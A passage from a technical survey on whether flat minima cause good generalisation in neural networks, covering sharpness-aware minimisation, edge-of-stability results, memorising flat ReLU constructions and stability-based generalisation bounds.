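The sign is reversed for the summed loss, so a higher correlation is better in both columns. Training speed was a better predictor than validation accuracy in every row, but still a weak one in the much larger DARTS space. The ten architectures ranked highest by training speed in that space averaged 93.64% accuracy, compared with 93.20% for the ten with the best validation accuracy.

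Ru and colleagues also trained architectures independently from scratch. Up to halfway through training, training speed ranked the architectures better than early validation accuracy did. Validation accuracy eventually ranks them better, because the training losses become too small to distinguish them. Ru and colleagues therefore recommend training speed as an estimate only for short training runs. They compare architectures under the same training settings.

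The theory explains less of this success than it might seem to. The marginal likelihood scores each example before the model has learned from it, but with SGD this is true only during the first epoch. Ru and colleagues found that the sum worked best when it included only the latest epoch. By then the network has usually seen every example many times, so the sum mostly measures how closely the network fits the training data.

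## Whether flatness causes good generalisation

Even a strong correlation between sharpness and test error would not show that flatness is the reason networks generalise. The usual causal argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Optimisers prefer flat minima.
2. Flat minima generalise well.
3. Therefore the preference for flat minima explains why trained networks generalise.

The first premise is true of several optimisers, but often in a weaker sense than the argument requires. The second is true only for some combinations of architecture and data.

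### What optimisers prefer

Gradient descent is unstable at very sharp minima, because a step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh along a direction with curvature h. It can therefore settle only at minima where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, h₁, is at most 2/η.

The stability condition sets an upper limit on sharpness but does not lead gradient descent to the flattest minimum. According to *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025), the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian usually rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. This regime is known as the edge of stability. Gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore often reaches solutions about as sharp as stability allows.

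Other methods do push towards flatter solutions. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) cites proofs that SGD with noisy labels and small steps favours a low Hessian trace among the networks that fit the data. But these proofs show only that the trace tends to fall locally, not that training reaches the lowest value.

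### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known method of this kind is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Instead of the training loss at w, it tries to minimise the highest training loss within a radius ρ of w. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at w.
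2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, which is roughly the worst point within the radius.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary SGD step with the gradient from step 3.

The method was motivated by a bound on the population loss that adds a term increasing with ‖w‖²/ρ² to the highest nearby training loss. SAM uses ordinary weight decay in place of that term. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so Foret and colleagues also let SGD train for twice as many epochs and reported its better result. These are some of their test errors:

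| Network and data augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic, 200 epochs | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet, AutoAugment, 1,800 epochs | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| Shake-Shake, AutoAugment | 1.9% | 1.6% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |

The gains are large for networks that others had already tuned heavily, but it is less clear that flatness causes them. Step 4 ignores how the worst point moves when w moves. Including this effect follows the gradient of the objective more closely, but performance got worse when Foret and colleagues did so. SAM also worked better when each processor computed its own uphill step from its share of the batch, although these steps no longer point towards the worst point for the whole batch.

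SAM can also flatten a network without changing its predictions. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², gradient descent stops once ab = 1. SAM keeps moving because the gradient at the uphill point is not zero. With small steps near the curve of solutions, each update shrinks the imbalance a² − b² by a fraction of about 2ηρ². The weights move from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), and the trace falls from about 100 towards 2. The function stays close to f(x) = x throughout, so this flattening cannot improve test error.

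### A useful regulariser and an explanation across models

Cheng and colleagues separate two questions about any measure: whether penalising it during training produces a better network in a particular setting, and whether lower values go with better generalisation across many trained networks. For example, weight decay often improves test performance, but the norm of the weights is an unreliable way to compare networks because of rescaling. They expect a measure that explains generalisation across many networks to be a promising regulariser too, but a good regulariser need not explain generalisation across networks.

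SAM's gains are not enough to establish that flatness causes good generalisation, because the uphill step could help for some other reason. To tell these explanations apart, we need cases where we know which minima are flattest and which generalise.

### Three outcomes for two-layer ReLU networks

Wen and colleagues built such cases from a simple task. Each input x is a list of k numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of the first two, y = x₁x₂. The other k − 2 numbers are irrelevant. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian of the squared loss, and trained networks with k = 30 and 100 examples, using SAM with a batch size of one. They compared four versions of a two-layer ReLU network, with simplified normalisation layers that rescale the hidden outputs but do not subtract their mean:

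| Architecture | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, if the training set meets a strict condition | Yes |
| Bias in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Wen and colleagues prove that flatness implies generalisation for networks without biases. Every flattest network that fits the data has a mean squared error of at most about k/n, up to logarithmic factors, provided n is at least of order k log k. The proof shows that the flattest networks have small weights, in the sense that the sum over hidden units of incoming norm times outgoing weight stays below a constant. The error bound then follows from a standard bound for networks with small weights.

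With batch normalisation, the near-flattest networks also ignore the irrelevant inputs. The theorem requires every setting of the other inputs in the training set to appear with all four combinations of x₁ and x₂, and those settings must be varied enough. In practice, SAM produced a network that mostly ignored the other inputs even without this condition. The first-layer weights for x₁ and x₂ had norms of about 42.5, while the largest norm for any other input was 5.65.

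**Some of the flattest networks generalise poorly, and so does SAM.** Adding a bias to each hidden unit reverses the result, because at least one of the flattest networks then gets every unseen input wrong. SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test performance was much worse and deteriorated further after 4,000 epochs. SAM also generalised poorly with a smooth version of ReLU. Because the baseline used weight decay, the experiment compares two regularisers, and weight decay, which penalises the norm of the weights, did better than SAM.

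**SAM can find networks that generalise even when some equally flat networks do not.** With layer normalisation, memorising networks can again be as flat as any network that fits the data, but SAM generalised almost perfectly. It still did so when Wen and colleagues capped the norm of the first layer to stop SAM from lowering the sharpness by enlarging those weights. Sharpness cannot explain why SAM found a network that generalises instead of an equally flat memorising one. Minimising sharpness may have led SAM to the flattest networks, but something else must have determined which of them it found, and Wen and colleagues do not know what.

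### How a flattest network can memorise

For the networks with biases, we can work out the lowest possible trace and then build a memorising network that reaches it.

1. When a network fits every example exactly, the trace is (2/n)Σ‖∇f(x_i)‖², where ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of the output for example i with respect to all the weights.
2. Suppose a hidden unit is active on x_i, with output u and outgoing weight v. The derivative with respect to the outgoing weight is u. The derivatives with respect to the k incoming weights and the bias are each +v or −v. The unit therefore adds u² + (k + 1)v² to the squared gradient.
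3. This is at least 2√(k + 1)|uv|. The products uv must add up to the label, which is +1 or −1, so each squared gradient is at least 2√(k + 1).
4. The trace is therefore at least 4√(k + 1), or 22.3 for k = 30.

To reach this minimum, every active unit must have u = √(k + 1)|v|, and its outgoing weight must have the same sign as the label.

The memorising network has one hidden unit for each training input x_i, which computes

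β · ReLU(x_i·x − (k − 1)).

If x = x_i, then x_i·x = k and the unit outputs β. If x differs from x_i in even one place, x_i·x is at most k − 2 and the unit outputs zero. We set its outgoing weight to y_i/β, so the network outputs the correct label on every training input. With β = (k + 1)^(1/4), the trace is exactly 4√(k + 1), so no network that fits the data is flatter. On every other input the output is zero. With 100 training examples, this network has learned 100 of the 2³⁰ possible inputs, or fewer than one in ten million. (Counting an output of zero as wrong gives an error of almost 100%. Breaking ties at random would give 50%.)

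A network that uses only four units computes the label correctly on every input. The units are β·ReLU(±x₁ ± x₂ − 1), one for each choice of signs, and the outgoing weight of each is the product of its two signs divided by β. Exactly one of these units is active on each input, so the trace is again 4√(k + 1).

The trace is the same for both networks because it depends only on the training inputs, where both networks have one active unit with the same output and the same size of outgoing weight. The derivative with respect to an incoming weight also does not depend on that weight's value, so ignoring the 28 irrelevant inputs does not make the network flatter.

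Without biases, a hidden unit cannot be reserved for one example in this way, because any unit with non-zero weights is active on at least a quarter of all possible inputs. To reach the lowest trace, such a unit must give the same output on every training input that activates it, and all of those inputs must have the same label. With enough examples, only units that depend on x₁ and x₂ in the right way can meet both conditions.

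### Flat minima in convex problems

Flat minima can also generalise badly in much simpler problems, where the loss is smooth and convex. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) call a minimum flat only if the training loss is exactly zero throughout a ball around it. They construct a problem in which such a minimum has a large population loss, while a sharp minimum generalises optimally.

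In a simpler case, each example contains each of 5,000 features with probability ½, and the loss adds ½·max(|w_i| − 0.1, 0)² for every feature i in the example. With ten training examples, there is a 99% chance that at least one feature appears in none of them. If one such feature has weight 1.1 and all other weights are zero, the training loss is zero everywhere within a distance of 0.1 of these weights, but the population loss is 0.25, because half of new examples contain that feature. If all the weights are 0.1 instead, the population loss is zero, although some small changes to the weights raise the training loss.

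Schliserman and colleagues show that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can also find minima that generalise poorly. They first study a version of SAM that moves to the true worst point within radius ρ. If the ball of zero loss has radius R and the step size is η, the population loss after T steps can be as large as order η²(ρ − R)²T. With a constant step size, the population loss stays large if ρ exceeds R by about 1/√T, even though the training loss tends to zero. Ordinary SAM has a similar lower bound of order η²ρ²T when R = 0, and it can also converge to a sharp minimum. In the same setting, gradient descent and SGD achieve a population loss of order 1/n.

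These are worst-case constructions. *Flatness and Generalization* objects that their losses are handcrafted and do not correspond to a real regression or classification task. The constructions refute the general claim that flat minima generalise, but they do not show how often flat minima fail on ordinary data.

### Guarantees from stability

The 2/η limit on curvature leads to bounds that need no prior, because it is enough to bound the generalisation gap of every network that meets the limit. In 2024, Qiao and colleagues did this for two-layer ReLU networks with a single input variable, showing that the gap of every stable network tends to zero as n grows, even if the labels are noisy.

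Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extend the result to inputs spread uniformly over a ball in k dimensions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the largest gap among stable networks is at most n^(−1/(2k + 2)). They also prove that no estimate of the population risk has a worst-case error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/(k + 1)). For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

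Halving the upper bound for stable networks takes 16 times as much data when k = 1, where the bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), and about four million times as much when k = 10. Even the lower bound takes over 10¹⁵ times as much data to halve when k = 100. So in high dimensions, flatness of this kind guarantees almost nothing at realistic sample sizes.

The proof shows where the guarantee breaks down. For inputs in a ball of radius 1, every stable network satisfies

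Σ |v_j|‖w_j‖g_j ≤ 1/η − ½ + 2√(2L),

where w_j and v_j are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit j, and L is half the mean squared training error. The factor g_j is small if the unit is active on few training inputs. For a unit whose threshold is at distance r from the centre of the ball, it behaves like (1 − r)^(k + 2). With k = 10 and r = 0.5, that is 1/4,096, so the unit's weights can be thousands of times larger than those of a unit near the centre without violating the limit. A high-dimensional ball has room for a huge number of such units near its surface, each active on only a few examples.

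Gradient descent does find networks like this. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, most units were active on at most 10% of the examples, and the network fitted the noise. Its mean squared distance from the noise-free values was 1.105, slightly above the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the distance was 0.055. The smaller step size is unlikely to explain the improvement, because it permits sharper minima.

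### The geometry of the data

A uniform ball is a poor model of images, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. In their later paper on data geometry, Liang and colleagues therefore consider inputs that lie on a mixture of q-dimensional balls inside a larger space. The bound then shrinks as n^(−1/(2q + 4)), where n is the number of training examples, so the exponent depends on q and not on the dimension of the larger space. For data on a set of lines (q = 1), halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

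On a sphere, the guarantee disappears altogether. For any n distinct inputs on the unit sphere, with labels between −D and D, there is a network with at most n hidden units that fits every label and has

h₁ ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n.

With 1,000 examples and D = 1, the largest eigenvalue is at most 1.003, so the network is stable for step sizes up to about 1.99, even if the labels are completely random. As in the XOR construction, this is possible because a hidden unit with a bias can separate any single point on a sphere from all the others. Removing the hidden biases again helps, and for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere it restores a bound of about n^(−1/4).

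In an experiment with 50 inputs and a noise variance of 1, a network trained on points from a sphere ended with a mean squared distance of 1.02 from the noise-free values, while one trained the same way on points from 20 lines ended at 0.07. Liang and colleagues also compared 30,000 MNIST images with the same number of random Gaussian inputs, using the same target function. Gradient descent soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on MNIST it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. The benefit of flatness therefore depends on a property of the data that sharpness measures alone do not capture.

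### Results for multi-index models

In June 2026, *Flatness and Generalization* set out to show that the flattest networks do generalise on more natural data, drawn from a multi-index model, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. The network has two layers, no biases and m hidden units, with k independent Gaussian inputs and n = k examples, where m is at least n. The activation σ must satisfy σ(αz) = α^c σ(z) for every α > 0, which holds with c = 1 for ReLU and c = 2 for squaring.

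The analysis first removes the rescaling symmetry by choosing the rescaling of each hidden unit that gives the lowest trace. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, there are then two main results:

- **Lowest trace.** Every network that fits the data has a trace of at least k^(c/(c + 1)) · m^(−(c − 1)/(c + 1)), which is √k for ReLU. If the first-layer weights are poorly aligned with the directions that determine the label, the trace is at least n^(c/(c + 1)) times larger, or √n times for ReLU.
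- **Generalisation.** With at least 2n hidden units, the excess population loss of the flattest networks is at most n^(−min(½, ε₁, ε₂)). Here the target must be within m^(−½)n^(−½−ε₁) of a suitable small network, and the standard deviation of the label noise must be at most of order m^(−½)n^(−½−ε₂).

The noise condition is strict. With 1,000 examples, 2,000 hidden units and labels of typical size 1, the full rate of n^(−½) requires the noise to have a standard deviation of at most about 0.00002.

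The first result also limits any bound that covers all sufficiently flat minima. Badly aligned networks can have a trace as low as (kn)^(c/(c + 1)) · m^(−(c − 1)/(c + 1)), so a bound that holds for every network up to that trace is vacuous. For ReLU with n = k = 10,000, the lowest trace is of order 100, and such bounds are vacuous once they cover traces of about 10,000. The earlier stability bound is also of little use here, because the factor n^(−1/(2k + 2)) is 0.98 even with n = k = 100.

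The theorems also hold only for one network at a time, as the paper acknowledges, and not for all the flattest networks together. This matters when n = k, because training chooses its network after seeing the data. Gaussian inputs are then linearly independent, so for each training input there is a hidden unit, even without a bias, that is active on that input and no other training input. A ReLU network with one such unit per example, scaled as in the XOR construction, reaches the lowest possible trace exactly. But on a new input about half of its units are active, and its output can be very wrong. In this setting, a bound for ReLU networks that depends only on the trace is vacuous however low the trace is.

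This memorising network does not contradict the generalisation theorem. The theorem applies to networks whose output weights are all at most of order 1/m when the first-layer weights have length 1, and the memorising network does not meet that condition. But the theorem is therefore about networks with small output weights, and some of the flattest networks have larger ones.

The experiments give partial support. They used 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, with random first-layer weights and output weights computed to minimise the trace. When the label depended on five directions, flatter networks had a lower population loss for every activation tested. When it depended on one direction and the activation was ReLU, the flattest networks generalised badly. None of these networks was trained by gradient descent, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to reach the flattest networks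 in this setting.

### From the premises to the conclusion

Even where both premises hold, the conclusion still requires a comparison with training that has no preference for flat minima. *Flatness and Generalization* cites work by Chiang and colleagues in which gradient-free methods also reached minima that generalise. These methods have no step size to make sharp minima unstable. One explanation is that minima that generalise occupy more of the weight space, so even an undirected search tends to find them. Flatness could then still matter as a measure of volume, but the optimiser's preference for flat minima would not be the cause of good generalisation.

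Flatness may also be a by-product of another property that improves generalisation, such as small weights or a simple learned function. In the XOR task without biases, the proof that flat networks generalise relies on showing that their weights are small. In the experiment with ten inputs, a penalty on the weights prevented overfitting where large steps did not. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes interpreting sharpness in terms of the complexity of the learned function and the model's inductive bias, instead of assuming that flatter is always better. A direct test would vary sharpness while holding the norm of the weights and the complexity of the function fixed. SAM does not provide this test, because it can change all three at once.
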